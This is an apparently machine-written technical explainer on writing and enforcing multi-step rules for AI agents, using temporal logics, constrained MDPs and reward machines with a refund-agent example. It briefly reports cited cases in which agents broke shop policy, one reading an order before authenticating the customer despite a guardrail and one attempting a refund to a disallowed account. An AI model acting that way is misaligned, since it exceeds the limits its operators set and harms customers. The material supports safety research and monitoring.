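# Specifying and enforcing multi-step behavioural constraints in training sequential AI systems

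## What is a multi-step constraint, and why does a per-example objective miss it?

A multi-step constraint is a rule about behaviour whose satisfaction depends on a sequence of steps rather than on any single step. Examples are "check for contraindications before recommending a drug" and "keep today's total spending under the limit". Such rules matter for robots, chat assistants in long conversations, and agents (here, language models that call software tools to carry out a task), all of which act over many steps. However, much of the training behind language models uses a per-example objective, a training loss that scores each input-output pair separately and adds up the scores.

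### Learning to act in sequence

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a next state. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The system also receives a numerical reward at each step. A Markov reward depends only on the current transition. The policy, π, is the rule that chooses the next action given the current state or history, and learning changes this rule. A trajectory is the full sequence of states (or observations) and actions in one run.

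Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect high reward over a whole trajectory. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the loop with a thermostat that observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to get more reward next time. The learner maximises the expected return J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

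Language models mostly learn from simpler objectives. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt with a good reply, and training raises the probability of that reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Preference optimisation uses a prompt x, a reply y₁ that a judge chose, and a reply y₂ that the judge rejected. In the common version, the developer first trains a separate reward model r to minimise −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here σ turns the difference in scores into a probability, so the loss falls as the chosen reply's score rises relative to the rejected reply's. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

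This drops most of the sequential setting. As Lambert points out, the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole reply counts as a single action, and the reply does not affect the next prompt. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call the result a degenerate one-step MDP. Its objective is the expected score of one reply, whereas agent training maximises a discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory.

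### A refund agent

Take a customer-service agent for an online shop. Its tools let it authenticate a customer, read an order, issue a refund and write to a refund log. The shop has given it these rules:

- authenticate the customer before reading an order;
- make at most two refunds per session;
- log every refund eventually.

The first rule is similar to one in an existing test suite for retail agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) reports a case from that suite in which a customer asked to return a digital camera. The agent read the order and disclosed its details without confirming the customer's identity, even though it was running with a guardrail model meant to enforce the shop's policy.

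Now suppose a customer has three faulty items on three orders, all eligible for a refund.

| Step | Action | Refunds so far | Refunds not yet logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authenticate the customer | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Read order A | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Refund order A | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Read order B | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Refund order B | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Log the refunds for A and B | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | Read order C | 2 | 0 |
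| 8 | Refund order C | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | Confirm the refunds to the customer and end the session | 3 | 1 |

A reviewer who saw only step 8 would approve it for the same reasons as step 3, because the refund goes to the right customer, for a faulty item, in the correct amount. But it is the third refund, so the session breaks the cap. The session also ends with one refund missing from the log. It is hard to attribute this violation to a single step, because at every step before the last the agent could still have written the entry later.

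Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, formally define this pattern as a trace that violates a safety property even though each action passes a safety check in isolation. In their example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Reading a file and sending an email are each ordinary work, but here they combine to leak confidential information.

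### The loss keeps no account across steps

Suppose a scorer evaluates each step in isolation and awards s points for any proper refund. A session with n refunds then earns n × s points from them. If s is positive, the third refund adds as much as the first, so three refunds score higher than two. If s is negative, the score discourages even the first refund. No value of s allows two refunds while discouraging a third. Switching to full reinforcement learning does not fix this by itself, because a Markov reward has the same limitation whenever the state omits the number of refunds so far.

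Scoring only the final reply also misses violations that leave the reply unchanged. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk with a written procedure and inserted single faults into correct runs. The refund tool pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, as a real payments interface would, so an agent can skip the check and still send the customer the same closing message. A judge model that read only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in the four categories that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. The desk is artificial and the test covers few models, but the reply-only judge's failure hardly depends on either limitation,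 because no judge can distinguish runs from identical inputs.

Even a score that reflects unsafe conduct can be too coarse if it is given only once, at the end. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, note that such a score can be similar for an agent that refuses a harmful task immediately and one that follows the harmful instruction for several steps before aborting.

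A model trained on separate examples can still see the whole conversation, so missing context does not explain why per-example training fails. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) describes how developers usually fit a conversation of H turns into a single-turn method by treating everything before the last reply as one long context and optimising only that reply. Supervised fine-tuning can likewise split a conversation into many examples, each with the full history up to one reply. So at step 8 the refund agent's input may well contain both earlier refunds. A labeller who reads that history could mark the third refund as wrong, and the loss would then discourage the model from issuing it.

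Per-example training can therefore teach parts of the cap, if someone does the counting and writes the result into the labels. But the loss has no term for the session. It averages errors over contexts, so it is the same whether ten errors occur in one session or are spread across ten. The logging rule is harder to label, even by hand, because postponing the entry is allowed at every step except the last.

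### The model helps to write its own inputs

The contexts in a training set come from human staff, an older model, or an earlier version of the agent being trained. In deployment, the agent must continue from a history that includes its own actions. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift.

Suppose the refund agent learned from the records of careful staff who always authenticated first. If it then reads an order too early, it faces a history unlike any training example, and it has never seen anyone notice the mistake, stop and ask for identification. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a maths tutor that makes a small logical error. The student objects or gets confused, the conversation no longer resembles the expert transcripts, and further errors become more likely.

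They also bound the damage. Let ε_t measure how far the learned policy's choices at turn t differ from those of the policy that produced the data, averaged over the histories in the data. The gap between the two policies' histories can grow by at most ε_t per turn, so a deviation at turn i can affect the reward at that turn and at every later one. Adding this up over H turns, with turns numbered from 0 and R the largest reward a turn can give, yields

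|J(π) − J(π_data)| ≤ R × [H ε₀ + (H − 1) ε₁ + … + ε_(H−1)].

If every ε is the same, the bracket equals ε × H(H + 1)/2, which is 55ε for ten turns and 1,275ε for fifty. The quadratic growth matches a 2011 result on imitation learning by Stéphane Ross and co-workers, which Wang and colleagues credit. The bound covers the worst case and is loose. In a fifty-turn conversation, it exceeds the largest possible difference in return once ε passes about 0.08, and real conversations often recover from a slip. Still, it shows why a small error on recorded histories is weak evidence about long sessions.

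Failing to track totals across steps and training on histories unlike the agent's own are separate problems, and a developer can fix one without the other. If an agent trains on its own sessions but each action is scored in isolation, it sees realistic histories but is still rewarded for a third refund that exceeds the cap. If the developer instead scores complete recordings of human staff against the cap, the score reflects the total number of refunds, but the agent is unprepared for its own mistakes. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, find both problems in current practice, where the available safety signals mostly judge single responses, or else come from behaviour other than the agent's own.

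### What a low training loss can certify

*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) formalises these worries. It considers a preference loss on a finite list of requests, each with a preferred safe response and a rejected one. It defines trajectory risk as the expected number of unsafe responses in a conversation of T turns, where the history so far determines what counts as unsafe. A third refund fits this definition well, but a missing log entry fits it badly because no particular turn is at fault. Proposition 3.1, which has three parts, states that without coverage assumptions, the value of the training loss gives no nontrivial upper bound on trajectory risk that holds across all distributions.

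By part (i), two policies can have identical losses while their trajectory risks differ by T, the largest difference possible. In the proof, the user opens with a message longer than any prompt in the training set. Every later history contains that message, so the whole conversation takes place outside the training data. The two policies agree on every training prompt, but on all other prompts one always responds safely and the other never does. They therefore have the same loss, but their risks are 0 and T.

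Part (ii) concerns repetition. Suppose that at each turn, given no failure so far, the chance of failure is at least p. The chance of getting through each turn safely is then at most 1 − p, so the chance of getting through T turns is at most (1 − p)^T, and the chance of any failure is at least 1 − (1 − p)^T. With p = 1%, that is at least about 39.5% over 50 turns and 63.4% over 100. To keep the chance of any failure under 1% over 50 turns, a system with a constant failure rate would need to fail at most about once in 5,000 turns.

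The calculation assumes at least a 1% chance of failure at every turn of every conversation that has had no failure so far. It does not assume that the turns are independent. An average failure rate of 1% does not guarantee this condition. If one conversation in a hundred fails at every turn and the rest never fail, the average is 1%, and only 1% of conversations contain a failure. If no conversation has more than one failure, the same average means that half of all fifty-turn conversations contain one. Per-example evaluations usually report a per-turn average, which cannot distinguish these two cases.

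Part (iii) covers failures within a response that a good score can hide. Preference training rewards a margin, which measures how far the model has shifted probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, relative to where it started. Suppose the rejected response begins with "Sure" and goes on to reveal the order. Training can produce a large margin just by making "Sure" rare. If its probability falls from 50% to 0.5%, the margin is at least 4.6 on the natural-log scale, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. But the model's behaviour after "Sure" may not have changed at all, in which case it will reveal the order as readily as before if a conversation ever reaches that point.

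The proposition depends heavily on the condition "without coverage assumptions". Coverage means, roughly, that the training contexts represent those the system will meet. The two policies in part (i) can do anything outside the training data, whereas real networks generalise, often well, from the examples they have seen. The proposition therefore shows that a low loss alone cannot certify a safe agent, not that per-example training produces unsafe ones. It also does not favour any rival method, because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it applies to every objective with supervision on finitely many contexts, including their own. This includes training on entire trajectories if the trajectories are a finite sample. Any bound requires further assumptions, and the same paper derives one from assumptions about coverage and transfer.

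### Stating a rule, training towards it, guaranteeing it

Specifying the refund cap means saying exactly which trajectories are acceptable. A one-line version leaves open whether a partial refund counts and whether a customer who reconnects has started a new session, so someone has to decide both.

Stating a constraint clearly does not ensure that a model will follow it. Kamath and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, with standing instructions that required refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a customer pressed for a refund to a different account, the model attempted it.

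Training towards a rule makes violations rarer, but how much rarer has to be measured, and the compounding calculation still applies to the remaining failure rate. A guarantee is a stronger claim that, under checkable assumptions, either no run can break the rule or the probability of a breach stays below a stated figure. The shop could get the first kind of guarantee for its refund cap without machine learning, by having the payment system reject a third refund request in the same session. This would not improve the agent's policy, and the agent might keep trying.

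One precise statement can serve several of these purposes. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write procedural rules in a formal language and use the same rules to score finished runs, to supply a training reward, and to check tool calls before they execute. For the refund agent, checking each call can stop the third refund before any money moves, but it cannot catch a missing log entry in the same way, because the agent may still write the entry until the session ends.

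## In what languages can a rule about a sequence be written?

To state its refund rules exactly, the shop needs a record of what happened at each step and a notation for patterns in that record. Elkoussy and Perez record each tool call's name, arguments, result and position in the sequence. A labelling function then turns each entry into the set of basic facts, called atomic propositions, that are true at that step. The refund agent needs the propositions *auth* (the agent authenticated the customer), *read*, *refund* and *log*. The labelling function must use the result of the call, because a failed login attempt should not make *auth* true. Some facts, such as what the customer asked for, appear only in conversation. Someone writing a rule in the language of *MENTOR* (2026), a system for supervising tool-using agents, also declares which requests to extract from the text.

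### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), plus four temporal operators. The definitions below follow Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Let w be an infinite trace, with steps numbered from 0, and let w[j:] be the part of it from step j onwards. An atomic proposition holds on w if it is true at the first step of w. Then:

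- X φ ("next") holds on w if φ holds on w[1:];
- F φ ("eventually") holds on w if φ holds on w[j:] for some j ≥ 0;
- G φ ("always") holds on w if φ holds on w[j:] for every j ≥ 0;
- φ U ψ ("until") holds on w if ψ holds on w[j:] for some j ≥ 0, and φ holds on w[k:] for every k < j.

The formula a U b ("a until b") requires a to hold at every step until b does. In the tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), the formula is true on a trace where a holds for the first two steps and b holds at every step after that. It is false if neither holds at the second step, because a has stopped holding before b begins.

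The refund agent's three rules become:

- authenticate before reading: ¬read W auth
- at most two refunds: ¬F(refund ∧ X F(refund ∧ X F refund))
- log every refund eventually: G(refund → F log)

The operator W is a weaker form of until. φ W ψ abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, so ψ never has to happen. If the rule used U instead, a session in which a customer only asks about opening hours would break it, because the agent never authenticates anyone. The formula for the cap forbids a refund followed later by a second and then a third. Each X starts the search for the next refund one step after the previous one. Without the X operators, a single refund could count as all three, so even one refund would be a violation.

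Now take the nine-step session from the previous section, in which the agent issued three refunds and logged two. LTL is defined on infinite traces, but Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, point out that one can always extend a run that stops by adding dummy events for ever. Here these are steps at which no proposition is true. The logging rule then works out as follows:

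| Step | True at this step | F log | refund → F log | G(refund → F log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | auth | true | true | false |
| 2 | read | true | true | false |
| 3 | refund | true | true | false |
| 4 | read | true | true | false |
| 5 | refund | true | true | false |
| 6 | log | true | true | false |
| 7 | read | false | true | false |
| 8 | refund | false | false | false |
| 9 | none | false | true | true |

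The table is easiest to fill in from the bottom, because each entry depends only on the current step and later ones. No log entry follows step 6, so F log is false from step 7 on. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, which happens only at step 8. That failure makes the last column false at step 8 and every earlier step. The verdict on the session is that column's entry for step 1, so the session violates the rule.

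### Safety, liveness and the classes of rules

After step 8, the agent cannot undo the third refund, which broke the cap, but it could still write the missing entry that the logging rule requires. Leslie Lamport suggested names for this distinction in 1977. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and every violation shows up in a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, and any finite prefix can be continued in a way that satisfies it. The authentication rule and the cap are safety properties, and the logging rule is a liveness property.

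Many rules combine safety and liveness. For example, the formula ¬read U auth is equivalent to the safety property ¬read W auth together with the liveness property F auth. Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

A system can satisfy a specification made only of prohibitions by doing nothing. In Manna and Pnueli's example, two processes must never use a shared resource at once, and a program satisfies this rule if it never lets either process use the resource. Likewise, a refund agent that answers every message with an apology satisfies all three of the shop's rules. The shop also needs a rule that requires action, such as G(eligible → F refund), and that rule needs an exception for the customer with a third faulty item.

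Adding a deadline turns a liveness rule into a safety rule. If the agent must log each refund within three steps, it has broken the rule once three steps pass without an entry. In LTL, the rule is G(refund → (X log ∨ X X log ∨ X X X log)).

Manna and Pnueli also classify rules more finely, by asking which prefixes of a trace are acceptable and how often they occur. With the finitary rules at the bottom, this gives the seven classes that Yang and colleagues use:

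| Class | When a trace satisfies the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | The first H steps settle the verdict, for some fixed H | authenticate within three steps: auth ∨ X auth ∨ X X auth |
| Safety | Every prefix is acceptable | never leak: G ¬leak |
| Guarantee | At least one prefix is acceptable | write a log entry at some point: F log |
| Obligation | A logical combination of safety and guarantee rules holds | F log ∧ G ¬leak |
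| Recurrence | Infinitely many prefixes are acceptable | keep making backups: G F backup |
| Persistence | All but finitely many prefixes are acceptable | stop retrying at some point: F G ¬retry |
| Reactivity | A logical combination of recurrence and persistence rules holds | if requests keep coming, keep serving them: G F request → G F serve |

The classes form a hierarchy. Neither safety nor guarantee contains the other, and their overlap is exactly the finitary class. Obligation contains both. Recurrence and persistence each contain obligation, but neither contains the other. Reactivity contains all the other classes. Negation turns a safety rule into a guarantee rule and a recurrence rule into a persistence rule, and vice versa. For example, "never leak" is a safety rule, and its negation, "leak at some point", is a guarantee rule.

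On infinite traces, the logging rule is a recurrence property. The agent eventually logs every refund if and only if infinitely many prefixes of the trace leave no refund unlogged.

A robot task in Goodall and colleagues' tutorial belongs to the obligation class. The robot must collect at least three items, then press a button exactly once, and from then on stay out of a dangerous zone. Collecting the items and pressing the button are guarantee requirements, and staying out of the zone afterwards is a safety requirement. The formula uses "items collected ≥ 3" as an atomic proposition, so the labelling function counts the items and the formula needs no nested operators like those in the refund cap.

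In practice, most rules belong to the lower classes of the hierarchy. In the documentation for Spot, a software library that analyses temporal formulas, the page *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli* sorts 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and co-workers published in 1998. When each pattern is assigned to its most precise class, 37 are safety rules, 12 are recurrence rules and six fall in other classes. The large share of safety rules makes enforcement easier, because a monitor can catch a breach of a safety rule at the step where it occurs. The class also determines whether a learner can be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy, which a later section discusses.

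### When the trace ends

A customer-service session ends, so infinite traces are an awkward model of it. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study LTLf, which uses the same syntax as LTL but evaluates each formula on a finite trace. F φ now means that φ holds at some step up to and including the last, and G φ means that φ holds at every step up to and including the last. X φ requires a next step at which φ holds.

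"Eventually log" therefore becomes decidable when the session ends, so the rule depends on what counts as the end of the session. If the connection drops after a refund and the shop treats the session as over, the agent has broken the logging rule, even if it would have written the entry at the next step. If the shop limits sessions to 200 steps, all its rules become finitary, because every verdict is known within 200 steps.

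Some formulas mean different things on infinite and finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F φ requires φ to hold infinitely often, while F G φ requires it to hold permanently from some point on. A trace that alternates forever between b and an empty step satisfies G F b but not F G b. On a finite trace, both formulas require only that φ hold at the last step. G(refund → F log) keeps its intended meaning on finite traces because the implication separates the two operators.

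The next operator, X, is easy to misuse on finite traces. Suppose the shop forbids two refunds in a row and writes G(refund → X ¬refund). This is correct on an infinite trace. On a finite one, X ¬refund requires a next step, so a session that ends with a refund violates the rule even if that refund was the only one. The correct version is G(refund → ¬X refund), because ¬X refund is also true when no next step exists.

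Developers may also find rules about the past more natural to write. *MENTOR* adds the operator O, "once", to LTLf, so that G(read → O auth) requires an authentication at the same step as each read or earlier. This is nearly the same rule as ¬read W auth, but it suits a check just before a call because it refers only to what has already happened.

LTLf has limits even within a single session. De Giacomo and Vardi show that it cannot express that a trace has an even number of steps. For the same reason, it cannot express "run an audit at every tenth step, with extra audits allowed in between". LTLf can count up to a fixed number, as the refund cap shows, but it cannot count in repeating cycles. They propose a richer logic, LDLf, which adds regular expressions (patterns with repetition) and can state such rules. Checking whether a formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete in both logics, so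 the added expressiveness does not put this problem in a higher complexity class. Neither logic can require a session to contain exactly as many log entries as refunds when the number is unlimited, because that needs an unbounded counter.

### Amounts, deadlines and budgets

An atomic proposition is true or false, so plain LTL has no amounts in it, and its steps have an order but no duration. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals, adds both. Its atoms are inequalities on measured quantities, such as x(t) ≤ c, and its temporal operators carry time intervals:

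φ ::= f(x(t)) ≤ c | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U_[a,b] φ

The formula φ U_[a,b] ψ holds at time t if ψ holds at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ holds from t until t′. F_[a,b] and G_[a,b] follow as before. If u(t) is the value of refunds not yet logged, then G(u > 0 → F_[0,60] u ≤ 0) requires any backlog to clear within 60 seconds. Because the atoms are numerical, one can also measure the margin by which a signal satisfies a formula, which a later section uses as a training loss.

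STL atoms compare values but do not add them up over time, so a limit on total spending needs a running total as one of the signals. ContrAgent, a supervisor for language-model agents in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), takes a similar approach with LTLf. It computes each arithmetic atom from the current event and a stored session state. If the state holds the amount spent so far, G(refund → spent + amount ≤ 500) enforces a limit of 500. The arithmetic happens outside the temporal formula, which still receives only true or false at each step. In plain LTL, by comparison, a cap of k refunds takes k + 1 nested "eventually" operators.

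Reinforcement learning has its own way of stating a budget, the constrained MDP. Each action has a cost c, and the policy must satisfy

E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ C,

where γ discounts later costs as it does later rewards. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC2*, describe this as one of the main forms of constraint in safe reinforcement learning. It suits harms that accumulate, such as energy use, or many small errors that are each tolerable.

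It is a poor match for the refund cap, however. Suppose each refund adds 1 to the total cost, the limit is 2 and there is no discount. A policy that issues no refunds in 99 sessions out of 100 and 200 refunds in the remaining one averages exactly 2 per session, so it satisfies the constraint. Goodall and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, that the constraint limits an expectation and not every trajectory. They add that discounting lets a policy push violations far into the future. With γ = 0.99, a violation of cost 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total.

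A sum also ignores order. If reading and authenticating each have a fixed cost, the undiscounted total is the same whichever comes first. The developer can instead put a cost on reading before authentication, but then the state must record whether authentication has happened. The budget becomes strict if all costs are non-negative and the limit is zero, because the expected cost is then zero only if violations have probability zero.

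### Rules with a probability in them

For many rules, zero violations is more than a developer can promise. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts the tolerance into the formula. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give this grammar, in which Φ describes states and φ describes paths:

Φ ::= a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | Φ ∨ Φ | P≥q(φ)

φ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ W Φ

P≥q(φ) is true in a state if a path starting there satisfies φ with probability at least q, given the policy and the environment. P≥0.99(¬read W auth) therefore requires at least a 99% chance that a session follows the authentication rule. A conjunction of such formulas can be used to set a different tolerance for each harm, such as a stricter one for leaking an address than for miscalculating a refund.

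In this grammar a temporal operator applies only to state formulas, so each temporal operator needs its own probability, and P≥0.99 cannot go around the whole logging rule G(refund → F log). The closest formula requires that after every refund the chance of a later log entry is at least 99%. This is a weaker guarantee in a long session, because small chances of failure compound over many refunds. The training objective that Yang and colleagues analyse avoids this problem by maximising the probability that the whole trace satisfies an LTL formula. But this objective sets no minimum probability, so the best achievable policy may still fall short of what the shop needs.

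Nesting also allows rules about what could happen, such as "at every point, the chance of reaching a human member of staff is at least 95%". LTL cannot express such rules because it describes only the run that actually occurs. If a customer never asked for a human, the trace does not show whether one was available.

A single finished session cannot show whether a system satisfies a probabilistic rule either. To claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of sessions violate a rule, a tester relying only on samples needs 299 independent sessions without a violation, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

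### Every customer and every order

The logging formula has a gap that the worked example did not expose. If the agent refunds orders A and B and then logs only A, G(refund → F log) is true, because a log entry does follow each refund. The proposition *log* does not identify the order. First-order LTL closes the gap by letting variables stand for things:

∀o G(refund(o) → F log(o))

For every order o, a refund of o requires a later log entry for o. If the shop knew in advance that a session could involve only orders A, B and C, it could write this rule as three propositional formulas, one for each order. No fixed list of such formulas can cover an open-ended set of orders.

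De Giacomo and Vardi prove that LTLf has exactly the expressive power of first-order logic over finite ordered traces. The variables in that result stand for time steps, while the variables here stand for orders or customers, so there is no contradiction.

Several rule languages for agents include some version of this. *MENTOR* gives each proposition a parameter for the entity it concerns, but the parameter alone does not restrict the proposition to calls about that entity. The rule's writer must add a condition that matches the call to the entity, such as requiring the order number in the call to equal o. Without that condition, a log entry for A would again count for B. Kamath and colleagues translate their rules into first-order logic and fill in concrete values from the trace. Their rules can refer to the tools' current state and to earlier outputs, so a rule can require the refund to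 match the price that an earlier call returned. They cannot refer to the output of the call the agent is about to make, because that output does not exist yet.

Checking a first-order rule on a recorded session is straightforward, because the record contains finitely many orders. Reasoning about the rules themselves is much harder. In full first-order temporal logic, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules is consistent.

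### Rules that compare traces

Suppose the agent can see other customers' records, and the shop wants the agent's replies to reveal nothing about them. In one session, another customer, Ms Lee, has an unpaid debt on record, and the agent tells Mr Khan that his refund will take five days. In a second session, Mr Khan writes the same messages but Ms Lee has no debt, and the agent tells him the refund will take two days. Neither conversation looks wrong by itself, because the leak is the difference between the two replies.

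This requirement, called non-interference, is that secret inputs must not affect what an outsider observes. No rule about single traces can express it, whatever logic the rule is written in. Such a rule defines a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. A system that could produce only the five-day session would leak nothing, so the set must include that trace. For the same reason, it must include the two-day trace. But then a system that can produce both also satisfies the rule, even though it leaks.

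Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements on whole sets of traces. The logic HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over traces and can express many hyperproperties. Non-interference is written as the requirement that, for all traces π and π′, if the public inputs always agree, the replies always agree. Equal treatment can be written in the same form, for example as the requirement that customers whose cases differ only in their names receive the same decision.

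A monitor watching one session cannot detect such a violation. A tester can look for one by rerunning a session with the secret changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two replies may differ without any leak, and the tester has to compare the distributions of replies over many runs. The shop could instead adopt a stricter rule about single traces that forbids the agent to read other customers' records. A monitor can enforce this rule, and it prevents the leak if the secrets can't reach the agent any other way. However, the rule also blocks harmless uses of the records.

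### The languages compared

| Language | Example rule | What it can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Authenticate before reading: ¬read W auth | Order, prohibition, eventual and repeated events on infinite traces | Amounts, durations, probabilities, what could have happened |
| LTLf | Log every refund before the session ends: G(refund → F log) | The same patterns on a finite session, with a definite verdict at the end | Repeating cycles, such as an audit at every tenth step |
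| Signal temporal logic | Clear the logging backlog within 60 seconds: G(u > 0 → F_[0,60] u ≤ 0) | Numerical thresholds and deadlines in real time | Running totals, unless one of the signals supplies them |
| Expected cost budget | At most two refunds per session on average | Accumulated amounts and trade-offs between small harms | Order, unless the state records it; a non-zero cap on every single run |
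| PCTL | Authenticate before reading in at least 99% of sessions: P≥0.99(¬read W auth) | Tolerated failure rates, and the chances that remain open at each point | One probability for a whole nested LTL formula; a verdict from a single session |
| First-order LTL | Log each refunded order: ∀o G(refund(o) → F log(o)) | Rules about every member of an open-ended set | Comparisons between separate runs |
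| HyperLTL | Replies do not depend on other customers' records | Non-interference and equal treatment across runs | Probabilities, without a further extension |

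## How does a rule about the past become a score at each step?

A formula such as ¬read W auth judges a whole trace, but a reinforcement learner needs a number after every action. The standard construction gets from one to the other as follows:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace one step at a time.
2. Let the labelling function tell the automaton which facts hold at each step.
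3. Combine the automaton's state with the environment's state to form a product MDP.
4. Attach rewards to the transitions of the product.
5. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the product.

### From formula to automaton

The translation splits a formula into a demand on the current step and a demand on the rest of the trace. For weak until, the split is

φ W ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ W ψ)).

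For ¬read W auth, this leaves three cases. If *auth* is true now, the trace has satisfied the rule and nothing remains to check. If neither *auth* nor *read* is true, the same formula applies to the next step. If *read* is true without *auth*, no continuation can satisfy the rule. Each case corresponds to one state of the automaton:

| Current state | Facts at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
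| waiting | *auth* | authenticated |
| waiting | neither *auth* nor *read* | waiting |
| waiting | *read* without *auth* | violated |
| authenticated | anything | authenticated |
| violated | anything | violated |

The automaton's only record of the past is its current state. After forty messages of small talk, it is still in "waiting", the state it started in, because small talk makes no difference under the rule.

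The refund cap needs four states (no refunds, one, two, violated), and the logging rule needs two (clear, pending). To apply all three rules at once, the shop can run the automata in parallel and combine their states into one, which has at most 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible values. Software can translate such rules into automata. Shao (2025) uses Rabinizer 4 for this in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*.

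### Running the automaton beside the environment

Suppose the environment's state is just the latest message the agent received, either from the customer or from a tool. Here are two sessions that begin with the same question about a return:

| Step | Good trace: action | State pair afterwards | Bad trace: action | State pair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (customer's question, waiting) | none | (customer's question, waiting) |
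| 1 | Authenticate | (login accepted, authenticated) | Ask which order | (customer names order A, waiting) |
| 2 | Ask which order | (customer names order A, authenticated) | Read order A | (details of order A, violated) |
| 3 | Read order A | (details of order A, authenticated) | Authenticate | (login accepted, violated) |

In both traces, the agent reads the order just after the customer names it, and the tool returns the same details. The environment state, the action and the next environment state are the same in both, so a Markov reward that depends only on these must score the two reads equally. The automaton's state distinguishes them, because it is "authenticated" before the read in the good trace and "waiting" before the read in the bad one.

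The product MDP uses these pairs as its states. If u is the automaton's state, δ its transition function and L the labelling function, the transition probabilities are

P′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The automaton has no effect on the environment, and its next state follows from its current state and the latest transition. The next pair of environment and automaton states therefore depends only on the current pair and the action, which is the Markov property. A reward on the product can penalise an early read using only the current pair and action, because the pair already contains the part of the history that matters to the rule. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that a policy that uses only the current pair amounts to a policy with finite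 memory in the original environment.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the simple version by

- a finite set of states U;
- a start state u₀;
- a set of terminal states F, possibly empty, which end the task;
- an update function δ_u(u, σ), which gives the next state when the machine is in state u and σ is the set of true facts;
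- a reward function δ_r(u, σ), which gives the reward for that step.

In the general version, δ_r assigns each machine state a reward function r(s, a, s′), so the reward can also depend on details of the environment. A machine with a single state can express any Markov reward.

In one example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The state machine moves to a second state when the robot picks up coffee, and reaching the office earns a reward of 1 only in that state. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

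No fixed score per refund can express the refund cap, as the first section showed, but a reward machine with three states can:

| Current state | Facts at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no refunds | *refund* | one refund | +1 |
| one refund | *refund* | two or more | +1 |
| two or more | *refund* | two or more | −5 |
| any | no *refund* | unchanged | 0 |

Without discounting, a session with two refunds earns 2 and a session with three earns −3. This machine penalises every refund beyond the second. If it penalised only the first breach, an agent that had already exceeded the cap would face no penalty for issuing a fourth refund.

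For the logging rule, the machine can give a penalty if it is in the state "pending" when the session ends. This requires the labelling function to report the end of the session as a fact.

### Learning on the product

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can now run on the product. Toro Icarte and colleagues use Q-learning as their baseline. It keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in the pair (s, u). After each step, it moves that estimate part of the way towards

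r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The only change from standard Q-learning is the extra index u. The standard guarantee carries over, so with a finite table of estimates the algorithm converges to an optimal policy provided that it keeps trying every action in every pair.

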